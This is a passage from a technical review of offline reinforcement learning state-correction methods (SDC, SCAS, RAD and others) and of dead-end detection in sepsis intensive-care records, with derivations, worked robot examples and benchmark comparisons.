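Returning to a familiar state can be dangerous even when both the current state and the familiar one are safe. Suppose the robot is standing in its wide stance and the nearest logged posture is mid-stride, with one foot in the air. To reach that posture, it must shift its weight and lift a leg, which may be riskier than standing still. Similarly, if a car has swerved onto an empty hard shoulder and the log shows only cars in lanes, returning immediately means merging into traffic at low speed. SDC and DASP compare only the predicted next state with their target, so they treat a route that starts well as a good correction even if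 it becomes dangerous three steps later.

In the invented example, the nudge might leave the robot in a new posture from which standing still ends in a fall 10% of the time. Returning to the logged split would raise that risk to 63%. This assumes that the policy can stand still in a posture it has never trained in, which a supporter of state correction would reasonably doubt. Whether returning is safer depends on the policy's risk where it is and its risk after returning, and the distance to the log doesn't measure either one.

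### The objection that returning is too mechanical

Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, criticise SDC on related grounds. (They also developed OSR.) In their view SDC forces the agent back to the dataset mechanically and ignores the reward it could earn where it is. They add that no evidence shows a return to be the best behaviour from a disturbed state. Their first remedy, which they call aggressive SDC, puts the immediate reward into the correction:

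minimise λ · [ D( M(·|ŝ, π), U(·|s) ) − R(ŝ) ]

D is a distance between the predicted next states and those in the log, and R(ŝ) is the expected reward for the policy's next action from the disturbed state ŝ. The policy can now stay farther from the target if doing so raises the expected reward enough. The actual algorithm, C-CQL, makes roughly the same trade-off through the value estimates, using the same extra term as OSR-v.

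C-CQL averaged 79.6 on 15 D4RL logs, against 70.2 for SDC. Nearly four-fifths of that gap comes from two medium-replay logs, the hopper's (101.2 against 48.2) and the walker's (87.8 against 30.3), both recorded while the robots were still learning to walk. On the cheetah's medium-replay log, where a fall never ends an episode, the two methods scored 48.5 and 47.3. This is what one would expect if forcing a robot back to familiar states does the most damage when the log contains many falls. The evidence is only suggestive, because the methods differ in other respects and Jiang and colleagues took the SDC scores from the original SDC paper.

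A second test fits the objection less well. The researchers trained policies on medium-expert data and then added noise to the robots' observations, at three levels for each of three robots. SDC scored higher than C-CQL in four of the nine cases, including all three with the cheetah. With the most noise on the hopper, plain CQL scored 74.5 and slightly beat both, although it has no state correction.

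The objection is mainly about lost reward, and its remedy, adding immediate reward to the correction, covers only one step. This makes the correction less mechanical but could also make it favor a step that leads to a fall. A robot pitching forward, for example, may be moving fast and receiving high reward in the step before it hits the ground.

### Does better detection of unfamiliar states give better policies?

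If familiarity were a good guide to safety, a method that recognises unfamiliar states more accurately ought to produce safer policies. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* tests a related question, whether better detection of OOD data leads to better policies. Its method, GORMPO, learns a simulator from the log and lets the policy practise there in short runs, usually of five steps. It does not train the policy to return from disturbed states. Instead, it lowers the reward for any simulated step that leads somewhere sparse:

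r̃ = r̂ − λ · tanh( max( τ − log p(s′, a), 0 ) )

Here r̂ is the predicted reward and p(s′, a) is the joint density of the next state and the action. The researchers set the threshold τ so that about 1% of held-out logged data falls below it. There is no penalty when the density is above τ, and the tanh function keeps the penalty below λ however sparse the region is.

GORMPO's predecessor, CORMPO, comes from *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*. It subtracts λ(τ − log p(s, a)) without the cut-off at zero, so it also gives a bonus in dense regions. In a robot log that continues after each fall, lying on the floor would probably get the largest bonus. CORMPO's performance guarantee also weakens as the largest possible bonus grows. GORMPO keeps the penalty but drops the bonus, so its density term would neither reward nor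 penalize a dense region of falls.

Both papers use records from 379 patients in cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart pumps too little blood for the body's organs. A small pump assisted each patient's heart. A policy chooses the pump level, from 2 to 9, and should lower it gradually while the patient stays stable. After processing, the records give 17,865 samples.

In this dataset, familiarity and safety are correlated to some extent. Most patients received enough support and remained stable, and cases with too little support and an unstable patient are rare. Clinicians mostly kept patients out of this dangerous region, so the data there is sparse and a density penalty has a sensible effect. But the same penalty would apply to a sound treatment that clinicians seldom tried. This matters for weaning, which requires the policy to reach low pump levels. In simulation, CORMPO received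 a reward of 0.687, compared with 0.557 for the clinicians' recorded actions. Its weaning score of 0.173 was also higher than the clinicians' 0.053, but about half the 0.345 of a policy trained by plain imitation, which received far less reward.

GORMPO fitted five kinds of density model to each dataset. To test detection, it added noise to copies of some logged records and measured how well each model separated the noisy copies from the originals. It then trained a policy with each model and compared the results.

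| Task | Strongest detector | Best GORMPO policy by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Heart pump | Neural ODE | Neural ODE |
| Cheetah | Variational autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
| Walker | RealNVP | RealNVP |
| Hopper | RealNVP | Diffusion model (tied with the autoencoder in one of two set-ups) |

The paper concludes that better detection generally yields better policies, except in tasks with highly uncertain dynamics, such as the hopper. Results on three of the four tasks support this, though not equally strongly. For the cheetah, adding the best density model to a basic simulator-based method raised the score from 63.7 to 89.9, a clear gain. For the walker, with a stronger base method, the score rose from 116.0 to 118.0, which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

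On hopper, with the stronger base method, the diffusion model scored 113.0 even though it was the worst at ranking noisy copies below originals. The best detector scored 95.5, hardly more than the 95.2 achieved with no density penalty. The researchers suggest that the diffusion model's likelihoods are so low that the penalty stays near its maximum. If so, the penalty barely separates familiar from unfamiliar states, and the improvement must come mostly from general caution.

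None of these scores measures safety directly. For the robot tasks, the researchers removed between 22% and 27.5% of each log, all from a region they designated "unsafe". They chose the region from plots of reward against the size of the action, not from records of falls, and by the paper's percentages it originally held more than half of each log. The cheetah's episodes always run to their full length, so for that task "unsafe" cannot refer to a fall that ends the episode. Because the researchers thinned the "unsafe" region, these logs are not evidence of whether danger and low density occur together in unaltered data.

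The medical results have a different weakness. The researchers evaluated every policy in a simulator trained on patient records, using six-hour runs and a reward based on blood pressure, heart rate and pulse strength. The simulator is probably least accurate for unstable patients, because the dataset contains few records of them. The GORMPO paper acknowledges that simulated evaluation limits what it can conclude about clinical safety.

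*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* also confines its policy to regions that the data support, but adds a separate cost function based on medical knowledge of safe physiological limits. This cost still applies inside the familiar region, where the recorded treatment may have been unsafe.

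## Do real records contain states from which failure cannot be avoided?

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, kills many patients in intensive care. Their records cover the last hours before death in detail, so those states count as familiar. If some of these patients could no longer be saved, a policy that steers towards familiar states could steer a patient into a state where death is unavoidable. The records are good evidence that in some states few patients survived the treatments doctors tried, but they can't prove that no treatment would have worked.

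Fatemi and colleagues searched such records for dead-ends with their method, Dead-end Discovery (DeD). It learns which treatments to avoid rather than looking for the best one.

### Dead-ends and rescue states

They formally define a dead-end as a state before the end of the record from which every sequence of later treatments leads to death with probability 1. The next state after a dead-end is therefore either another dead-end or death. A rescue state is one from which some choice of treatments leads to recovery with probability 1, though poor treatment can still take the patient out of it.

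A patient may spend many hours in a dead-end before dying and, as in the robot's log, nothing marks when the patient entered it. Life-Gate, a small grid world, reproduces this difficulty. In one region of the grid, each step moves the agent towards a "death gate" with probability 0.7 and leaves it in place with probability 0.3, whatever action it takes. The agent observes only its coordinates, which do not indicate that its actions no longer matter.

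### Two value functions

DeD learns two value functions from the same log, and neither uses the ordinary reward:

- Q_D gives −1 for a step that ends in death and 0 for every other step.
- Q_R gives +1 for a step that ends in recovery and 0 for every other step.

Both use a discount factor of 1, so a late death counts as much as an early one. A patient's total under Q_D is then −1 for a death and 0 for a survival. Q_D\*(s, a) is the true value of giving treatment a in state s when every later treatment is the best available, so −Q_D\*(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment. A value of −0.3 means that the patient would still have a 30% risk of death with the best later treatment.

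Q_D\* is exactly −1 for every treatment in a dead-end, and provably only there. With discounting, a dead-end could have the same value as a state where death is avoidable. At γ = 0.99, a certain death 50 steps away would count as about −0.6, the same as a 60% risk of dying at once.

Q_R\* is the highest achievable probability of recovery. If every record ends in either death or recovery, it equals 1 + Q_D\* and adds no information. But DeD estimates the two values with separately trained networks, which make different errors, so it raises an alarm only when both estimates are low.

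### Treatment security

Let P_D(s, a) be the probability that treatment a leads to a dead-end at the next step, and F_D(s, a) the probability that it leads directly to death. The authors call a policy π secure if, for every λ between 0 and 1:

if P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ

A treatment with an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or death may be chosen at most 20% of the time. Nobody can check this directly without already knowing where the dead-ends are. The authors prove that a simpler cap is enough:

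π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D\*(s, a)

The proof splits the deaths that follow a treatment into three groups. Some patients die at once (F_D), and some enter a dead-end (P_D). Others reach a state where survival is still possible but die despite the best later care, with a probability the authors call M_D. Together:

−Q_D\* = F_D + P_D + M_D

M_D can't be negative, so −Q_D\* is at least P_D + F_D, which is at least λ. Therefore, 1 + Q_D\* is at most 1 − λ, as the condition requires.

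"Secure" is a fairly weak requirement here. The cap still lets a policy choose a treatment with an 80% chance of disaster in one out of five cases, even if a harmless alternative exists. In the worst states, no policy can satisfy the cap. If there are 25 treatments and each carries a 97% risk of death, the caps on their probabilities add up to 0.75, but a policy's probabilities must add up to 1.

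### From values to flags

The team used MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital covering 2001 to 2012. Their cohort had 19,611 septic patients, of whom 17,730 survived and 1,881 died. Each record contains 44 variables, grouped into four-hour windows. The 25 treatments combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One network compresses a patient's history into a state, and two others estimate Q_D and Q_R.

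In theory, some threshold separates dead-ends from all other states, though it may lie very close to −1. The learned values are too imprecise to use that threshold, so the authors chose others by looking at where the values for survivors and non-survivors separated. A treatment gets a red flag when Q_D is at or below −0.25 and Q_R is at or below 0.75. The yellow-flag thresholds are −0.15 for Q_D and 0.85 for Q_R. To flag a state, they apply the same thresholds to its median estimates across the 25 treatments.

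The criterion for a red flag is therefore considerably weaker than the definition of a dead-end. In a red-flagged state, the median treatment carries an estimated death risk of 25% or more, but up to 12 treatments may have lower estimates. The paper uses the median because the lowest risk estimate is often wrong, especially for treatments the data barely cover. That choice is sensible, but it changes what the flag means, and the paper itself warns against reading red flags as mathematical dead-ends.

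### What the flags found

The test set for DeD contained records from 282 non-survivors and 2,660 survivors, none of which were used in training. The table gives the share of patients with a red flag at different times before the record ends. Rows for earlier times include only patients whose records go back that far.

| Hours before the end | State flagged, non-survivors | State flagged, survivors | Treatment flagged, non-survivors | Treatment flagged, survivors |
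|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

At four hours, these rates correspond to about 62 red-flagged patients who died and 8 who lived. A red flag at that point is a strong but uncommon sign of danger. Another 17.6% of non-survivors had a yellow flag, and about 60% had no flag four hours before death.

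The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because a survivor's record ends at discharge from intensive care, so the table compares patients about to die with patients about to leave. The histograms used to choose the thresholds also include test patients, so the reported error rates may be slightly lower than they would be on new patients.

To compare the treatments doctors gave with more secure ones, the study aligned the records of 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors at each patient's first flag, red or yellow. Estimated values in both groups fell sharply four to eight hours before the flag, as doctors increased fluids and vasopressors. Afterwards the survivors' values improved and the non-survivors' collapsed. Around this time, in both groups, the fifth-best of the 25 treatments had a clearly better estimated value than the treatment given.

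*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* suggests that treatment choices may have helped push patients into dead-ends. That is possible, since too much fluid can harm septic patients. But doctors also give more treatment to patients who are getting worse, which would produce the same pattern. This evidence is too weak to support the claim in the paper's introduction that 12% of treatments given to terminally ill patients reduce their chances of survival. It supports the narrower claim that DeD flagged about 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death.

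### DistDeD: looking at the worst outcomes

In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) argue that an average can hide serious risks. Their method, DistDeD, estimates a distribution of outcomes for each treatment and scores the treatment by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share α of outcomes. At α = 0.1, they draw 1,000 samples and average the lowest 100. They also train with CQL's penalty.

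CVaR is never higher than the ordinary average, so the security proof still holds with CVaR in place of Q_D. The cap on each treatment becomes stricter.

We can estimate how much stricter DistDeD is because the true outcome is either death (−1) or survival (0). If the probability of death is p, CVaR is −p/α when p is below α, and −1 otherwise. At α = 0.1, a 5% risk of death gives −0.5, which is DistDeD's threshold. DeD's threshold in the same comparison is −0.15, which corresponds to a 15% risk. These figures are only a rough guide because the learned distributions are imperfect, but DistDeD probably warns earlier partly because it raises the alarm at a lower risk of death.

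Both methods were also tested on newer records from the same hospital, covering 6,188 patients, of whom 836 died. DistDeD raised its first flag 10 hours earlier on average. The table below is calculated from the counts of patients who were never flagged, in a test group where 13.5% died.

| Method | Non-survivors flagged | Survivors flagged | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeD | 41% | 11% | 37% |
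| DistDeD, α = 1 (the ordinary average) | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 17% |

At α = 0.1, DistDeD misses few deaths but flags most of the patients who survive. Anyone who recovered was not in a dead-end, so most of its flags would be false if they meant "beyond saving". They may still be useful as prompts to look at a patient again, depending on how many alarms a ward can handle.

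DistDeD is also better at ranking patients by risk, which a lower threshold can't explain. Killian and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), roughly the chance that a random non-survivor gets a worse score than a random survivor. DeD scored 0.66 and DistDeD 0.79, which is the "20%" improvement in detection that their abstract reports. Adding only the CQL penalty to DeD raised its AUC to 0.77, so most of the gain does not depend on modelling the distribution.

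The study also works as a retest of DeD, though not an independent one, because Killian and Ghassemi worked on both papers.

### Why failures should stay in the log

Logged failures make bad targets for state correction, but DeD needs them to rule out treatments. Without the patients who died, no record would contain the −1 penalty. Q_D would then fit the data perfectly by being 0 everywhere, every cap would be 1, and DeD would approve every treatment. Deleting only the last step of each fatal record would have the same effect, because that step carries the whole penalty.

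Fatemi and colleagues instead train the networks on extra failures. Each training batch has 62 steps drawn from the whole log, plus two final steps from patients who died.

The invented robot log shows what deletion gains and loses. Of its 70 stumbles into E, 63 ended in a fall. Without those episodes, the log would hold seven stumbles and seven recoveries, and E would look perfectly safe. The correction targets would improve, since the share of SDC's targets after s that are stumbles would drop from 70% to about 19%. A designer can get this benefit without the loss by removing the falls from the list of destinations and keeping them as training data for the value estimates. (That requires some way of labelling them, which is a separate problem.)

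In MIT EECS's *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, Killian says that learning what to avoid takes less data than learning what is best. One theoretical reason is that a dead-end leads only to other dead-ends or to death, so its value doesn't depend on what happens anywhere else. Under some assumptions about the other value estimates, the security guarantee requires exact values only for dead-ends.

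Failures are most informative when compared with similar cases that went well. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a method that scores how critical each moment of treatment is by comparing matched groups. Among patients at risk of septic shock, it compares those who recovered with those who didn't. Among patients initially outside that risk group, it compares those who stayed stable with those who went into shock. Matching makes it less likely that differences in how sick patients were at the start will be mistaken for differences in what happened later.

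### Hidden differences between patients

Matching can only account for what the record contains. *medR* (2026) points out that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care. If doctors give more vasopressors because they can see at the bedside that a patient is failing, and the record doesn't include what they saw, vasopressors will be associated with death in the record even where they helped.

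Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors had very similar estimated values and severity scores before the first flag, and conclude that the two groups were not inherently different. But this shows only that the groups were similar in the data that the hospital recorded and the networks used.

Decisions to stop treatment are a more awkward problem. The paper counts the last recorded point before an expected death as the death itself, even when staff disconnected life support. Withdrawal is not one of the 25 treatments, so DeD can't distinguish such a death from one caused by the disease alone. The paper reproduces clinical notes for three patients who died as confirmation that dead-ends exist, but all three sets of notes also record decisions or plans to limit treatment. The notes are good evidence that staff expected these patients to die, but they can't show what continued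 treatment would have done.

Decisions to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment can depend on factors outside the model. *Predictors and outcomes of withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a study of intensive care in Singapore, linked withholding treatment to race and religion, and withdrawing it to a lower paying class in hospital. None of these is among DeD's 44 variables. The same links may not hold at the Boston hospital.

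*Critically ill metastatic cancer patients returning home after unplanned ICU stay* raises the possibility that doctors who expect a poor outcome limit treatment, and so help cause deaths that then seem to confirm the expectation. Some evidence from cardiac arrest points the other way. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports that none of the patients whose treatment continued despite a poor prognosis made an unexpected late recovery. Those doctors apparently judged well, but they had usually waited at least seven days, whereas DeD's records cover at most 72 hours.

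### Treatments nobody tried

Suppose 30 patients reached the same state and all of them died. Even if they were a fair sample, the true survival rate could be as high as 9.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to the treatments those 30 patients received.

The gap is much larger for sequences of treatment. With 25 choices every four hours, a 72-hour stay allows about 10²⁵ sequences. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* describes an earlier sepsis study that learned a treatment policy from 3,855 patients. Only a few dozen patients' worth of data effectively matched what the policy recommended.

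DeD's estimate for an untried treatment depends on how its networks generalise. If the estimate is too optimistic, a real dead-end looks escapable. Fatemi and colleagues note that if the estimates start at the pessimistic value of −1, the method may treat every untried option as a dead-end. The log doesn't contain the data needed to tell which estimate is right. The 25 treatments also exclude antibiotics and surgery, so an operation might still save a patient whom no dose of fluids or vasopressors could.

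One way to avoid the estimation problem is to build a complete model and calculate the answer exactly. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this for a benchmark that groups about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients into 716 clinical states. In this model, 87.5% of patients survive under the best possible policy and 63.3% under the worst. Treatment therefore matters a great deal in the model, but about one patient in eight dies even under the best policy.

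That still doesn't identify a dead-end. The total would be the same if no state were hopeless and every patient arrived with a 12.5% risk of death that no treatment could reduce. Grouping can also hide real dead-ends, because a group that mixes doomed patients with treatable ones will have a middling survival rate. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), who introduced the benchmark in *ICU-Sepsis*, warn against using it to draw conclusions that guide medical practice.

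## How does value-aware correction choose where to return?

A log that includes falls, dead ends and near misses can still contain states worth returning to, provided the correction method separates the better states from the worse ones. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) use estimated value to do this in their method, SCAS (short for "state correction" and "action suppression"). They object that earlier methods correct the policy towards all logged states impartially, which is a problem when many of those states are poor. SCAS still directs a disturbed robot towards states that followed nearby ones in the log, but it favours those with the highest estimated value.

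Value includes rewards much further in the future than the immediate reward that C-CQL adds to its correction. When a robot is pitching forward at speed, an accurate value estimate is low no matter how high the reward for the next step is.

### Deriving the target

Let N(s′|s) be the distribution of next states that followed s in the log. (SDC's transition model U estimates the same thing.) In the invented robot log, N gives the steady walk G a probability of 0.3 and the stumble E a probability of 0.7. SCAS looks for a new distribution, p, that puts more weight on valuable next states without moving too far from N:

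maximise over p: α · E[ V(s′) ] − KL( p ‖ N(·|s) ), with s′ drawn from p

The number α, zero or larger, sets the weight on value. The KL divergence keeps p close to N, and it is infinite if p gives positive probability to a next state that has zero probability under N.

This problem has an exact solution. Written out as a sum over next states, the objective is:

Σ p(s′) · log[ N(s′|s) · exp(αV(s′)) / p(s′) ]

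If the top of that fraction summed to 1, it would be a probability distribution and the whole expression would be minus a KL divergence. Dividing the top by its own sum, Z(s) = Σ N(s′|s) · exp(αV(s′)), makes it one:

N\*(s′|s) = N(s′|s) · exp(αV(s′)) / Z(s)

The objective then equals log Z(s) − KL(p ‖ N\*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is smallest when p = N\*, so N\* is the best target.

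SCAS weights each next state by its share of the logged transitions from s, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the state's value. At α = 0 every factor is 1, so value doesn't affect the correction. As α grows, the target concentrates on the highest-value state that followed s in the log. A state that never followed s in the log gets zero weight, however high its value.

### The stumbling robot again

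Let V be the chance of never falling under the logged behaviour. G then has a value of 1, and E has a value of 0.1, because 7 of 70 robots recovered from it. At α = 1, the unnormalised shares are 0.3 × e¹ = 0.816 for G and 0.7 × e⁰·¹ = 0.774 for E, so E's normalised share is 0.774/1.589, or about 49%. The chance of a fall is nine-tenths of E's share.

| α | Share of the target on E | Chance of a fall |
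|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 63% |
| 1 | 49% | 44% |
| 2 | 28% | 25% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.3% |

These figures use the same assumptions as the value-blind calculation. A policy that must choose the option with the larger share would always stumble at low α and switch to the steady walk at about α = 0.94, where the two shares are equal.

The result also depends on which policy V evaluates. Suppose the quick step forward prevents falls from E, and the trained policy has learned to take it. For that policy, E has a value of 1, the same as G, so the exponential factors cancel and the target goes back to 70% on E. This is fine if the robot no longer falls from E, but if the value estimate is wrong, SCAS no longer steers away from the stumble.

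Value can help only where the log contains more than one option. When the hopper leans at 8 degrees, the only posture the log contains after that one is a lean of 9 degrees, so the target is 9 degrees at every α.

### Turning the target into a training loss

SCAS trains the policy so that the next state it reaches from a disturbed state ŝ resembles a draw from N\*(·|s), where s is the logged state before the disturbance. The logged next states are draws from N, so SCAS weights each record by exp(αV(s′))/Z(s) to use them as draws from N\*.

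Z(s) is awkward to compute, because it needs many next states for the same s and a log of continuous states usually has one. Mao and colleagues replace it with exp(αV(s)), which gives a simple weight:

w = exp( α(V(s′) − V(s)) )

As in SDC, each round of the correction adds a little noise to s (standard deviation 0.003) to get ŝ, then uses a dynamics model to predict where the policy's action leads from ŝ. SCAS multiplies the squared distance between the predicted state and the logged next state s′ by w, and adjusts the policy to make the result smaller.

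(The practical formula in the paper has the policy maximise this squared distance, so it needs a minus sign.)

For a given s, replacing Z(s) with exp(αV(s)) does not change the target, because each divides the weights of all next states by a single number. In the example, V(s) is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. At α = 5, a record leading to G has a weight of 23.3 and one leading to E has a weight of 0.26. Their ratio is 90, the same as in N\*.

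The swap does change how much each part of the log counts relative to the rest. The exact weight would give every logged state the same total influence, but the practical one gives less weight to a step on which value drops, even if that step is the only continuation on record. If the hopper's estimated value drops from 0.6 to 0.3 as it goes from 8 degrees to 9, w is e⁻¹·⁵, or 0.22. The target is still 9 degrees, but the pull towards it is about a fifth as strong as the pull along a step that keeps value level. For a log full of falls, this seems to me the more useful effect of the weight, and it doesn't follow from the derivation of N\*.

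However, the weight depends only on how much the value improves, regardless of its level. A robot in a dead-end goes from a value of 0 to a value of 0, so w = 1, the same as for a robot that walks steadily from a value of 1 to a value of 1. Records from the middle of a fall therefore count in full. They do little harm to a robot that is already bound to fall, but the policy network may repeat the same behaviour in a similar posture from which the robot could still recover.

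### The cap and the squared error

An exponential weight can become so large that a few records dominate training, so it is capped at 50. With α = 5, the cap takes effect when value rises by more than 0.78 in a step.

How often the weight hits the cap depends on the scale of the values. With values between 0 and 1, as in the example, it rarely does. If a walker that never falls is worth 100, almost any real improvement hits the cap. From a state worth 37, next states worth 40 and 100 would both get a weight of 50, while one worth 30 would get almost no weight. On that scale, SCAS still favors improvements over declines but barely distinguishes small improvements from large ones, and an α of 5 has a very different effect than in the table above.

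The squared distance is smallest when the policy aims at the weighted average of the next states, which may not be a logged posture. Suppose G is a lean of 2 degrees and E a lean of 12. A policy trained on records close to s would aim for about 9 degrees at α = 0, 6.9 degrees at α = 1 and 2.3 degrees at α = 5. In this example, a large α therefore also keeps the average close to one logged posture instead of between two.

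The policy's objective combines the whole correction with ordinary maximisation of Q. The authors set λ, the coefficient that balances the two, to 0.25. The paper reports strong benchmark results without further tuning of these settings.

The noise is as small as OSR's, so SCAS also depends on generalisation after a hard shove. But it should generalise somewhat better in one respect, because it uses the dynamics model to predict where an action leads from ŝ itself, whereas OSR copies the logged action. The policy can therefore learn that a lean of 8.2 degrees needs slightly more torque than a lean of 8.

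### Keeping actions inside the log

SDC uses conservative Q-learning to handle OOD actions, while SCAS is meant to handle them with the correction term alone.

Mao and colleagues support this with two propositions about keeping the policy's actions within the log. Both concern undisturbed states (ŝ = s) and assume a tabular setting, in which every state and action has its own entry and no generalisation is needed.

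The logic starts from the target. N\* gives no probability to a next state that never followed s in the log. If the policy's next states match N\*, then the policy can't be using any action that sometimes leads elsewhere, because some probability would end up there. When each action has one fixed outcome and no two actions share an outcome, this leaves only logged actions, and the matching policy can be written down:

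π(a|s) = π_β(a|s) · exp(αV(s′)) / Z(s), where s′ is the state that a leads to

An action that the behaviour policy never took has π_β(a|s) = 0, so the new policy never takes it either. The correction therefore constrains the support of the new policy's actions but not their density, so a rare action can become the usual one if it leads to a valuable enough state.

Without those conditions the result is weaker. The correction depends only on an action's predicted outcome, so it doesn't penalize an untried action that is predicted to lead where a logged one leads. Random outcomes weaken the constraint further. Suppose the only logged action reaches G half the time and E half the time, while an untried action is predicted to reach G nine times in ten and an unlogged state otherwise. At α = 5, nearly all of the target's probability is on G, and the policy matches it best by mostly choosing the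 untried action. That would be an improvement if the prediction were right, but the dynamics model was trained on the same log, which has no example of that action.

SCAS replaces some guesses about the value of untried actions with guesses about where those actions lead. I think this swap is reasonable when the physics is smooth, since a small change in torque usually makes a small change in posture, but less so at a contact, where a small change can determine whether a foot lands or misses.

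### Comparison with advantage-weighted regression

The weight in SCAS closely resembles an older one. Advantage-weighted regression, the method that wandered in the maze rooms in Singh and colleagues' experiment, imitates logged actions and gives more weight to those that did better than usual:

maximise E[ exp( A(s, a)/T ) · log π(a|s) ], where A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A is the advantage, which is how much an action's expected return exceeds the policy's average from that state. The temperature T has the same role as 1/α. When an action has one fixed outcome, A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s). This is the difference V(s′) − V(s) in the SCAS weight, with the step's reward added and the next state's value slightly discounted.

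The SCAS weight leaves out reward collected on the way. If a delivery robot earns 10 points for handing over a parcel, the value of its state drops by about 10 afterward. Advantage-weighted regression treats that step as neutral, because the reward makes up for the drop. The SCAS weight counts only the drop, so the record gets almost no weight. The Q part of the objective still counts the 10 points, so the robot won't necessarily stop delivering parcels, but the correction does not encourage it to deliver them. For a walker that earns about the same reward on every step, the omission hardly matters.

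The larger difference is in what each method trains the policy to do. Advantage-weighted regression trains it which logged action to copy in a logged state, but provides no training signal for states outside the log. SCAS weights destination states and trains the policy to reach them from states slightly outside the log.

### State correction after SCAS

In their later density-based method, DASP, Jiang and colleagues went back from SCAS's value-weighted target to one that ignores value. They criticize SCAS for depending heavily on a separately trained dynamics model, which they say is hard to learn from a fixed log and prone to compounding errors. Relying on a model that is hard to learn is a reasonable concern, although DASP also has to predict where an action leads before it can score the density there. The point about compounding errors is less convincing, because SCAS predicts a single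 step at a time and never feeds one prediction into the next.

*Beyond Non-Expert Demonstrations* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also addresses poor logs, but focuses on actions. Its method relies less on which actions the log contains and judges an action by its outcome, so the policy doesn't have to copy bad actions. This is a different problem from choosing which logged state to return to.

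The closest successor in spirit is *RAD* (2025), a method that searches the log for a good destination while the robot is running. SCAS, like the value-blind methods, does all its correcting in training. RAD builds a database of states from expert trajectories, each stored with the return that followed it, meaning the discounted reward the logged robot actually went on to collect. It then chooses a destination as follows:

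1. Find the stored states most similar to the current one, above a minimum similarity.
2. Look at what came after each of them, up to a fixed number of steps ahead, and keep the states whose return is close to the highest found.
3. Among those, pick the state with the longest stretch of logged trajectory still to come.

A small network estimates how many steps the robot will take to reach the destination. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, then fills in a path from the current state to that destination. The robot takes the first action and can then search again. On the simulated robots, this process takes about 0.11 seconds per action, compared with 0.05 seconds for the same planner without retrieval.

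RAD can pick a destination many steps away, whereas SCAS compares only immediate next states. With RAD, a leaning hopper could therefore aim for the upright posture at the end of a recovery, even if the next logged posture was a deeper lean. The third rule also makes postures from just before a fall less likely to be chosen, since little of their trajectory remains.

A logged return, however, reflects one episode and may depend heavily on luck. SCAS's value estimate roughly averages over similar situations, so E gets 0.1. RAD ranks a record of E from one of the seven episodes that recovered about as high as G, even if a patch of better grip saved those seven robots.

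RAD also uses "reachable" loosely. For the walking robots, it measures how similar two states are by the angle between the lists of numbers that describe them, which ignores overall size. It therefore treats two states as identical if every angle and speed in one is double that in the other, though a robot might recover easily from the gentler state and not at all from the other.

RAD seems to help from unfamiliar starting points. Its designers trained on medium-replay logs, then started the robots in states from logs of random behaviour. The hopper scored 90.2 with retrieval and 60.4 with the same planner alone, while the walker scored 85.8 with retrieval and 73.9 without it. The cheetah barely gained. When the designers replaced the retrieved destinations with random logged states, RAD mostly did worse than with no destination.

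Like SCAS, RAD can't return to states that aren't in the log. Its designers acknowledge that planning towards retrieved states is ineffective when there is no high-return state to retrieve. In one test they removed every logged route that entered one corner of a maze and started the agent in that corner. In the medium-sized maze RAD still scored 36.7, while every other method they tested scored zero. In the large maze RAD also scored zero, but its score rose to 47.8 after they restored a fifth of the removed data.

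## What do experiments show about returning to good states rather than any logged state?

Experiments moderately support the idea that a policy earns more reward if its correction aims at high-value states. They do not show whether such a policy also fails less often, because the papers report reward and do not count falls.

### The benchmark and its score

Nearly all of the evidence comes from D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark suite that pairs each log, typically a million steps long, with a simulator in which researchers can run the trained policy. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes D4RL as still the standard suite for offline continuous control.

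The locomotion tasks use the hopper, the two-legged walker and the cheetah, each with five grades of log. Two of these are the medium-replay and expert grades. Random logs come from an untrained policy, and medium logs come from a partly trained policy that Zhang and colleagues say performs about a third as well as the expert. Medium-expert logs mix medium and expert data equally.

In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and earns a reward only when it reaches the goal.

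Papers report a normalised score:

score = 100 × (policy's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

A policy as good as the expert scores 100, and a better one scores above 100. Fu and colleagues expected that methods that keep a policy close to the behaviour policy might fail on logs with poor trajectories. State correction that ignores the value of states has a similar weakness, so results on the lower-grade logs are the most relevant here.

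### SCAS against value-blind correction

Mao and colleagues ran SDC and OSR again for their comparison with SCAS. The table adds CQL, which has no state correction.

| Method | Locomotion total (12 logs, none of expert grade) | Maze total (6 logs) |
|---|---|---|
| SCAS | 810.1 | 410.8 |
| SDC | 714.6 | 289.2 |
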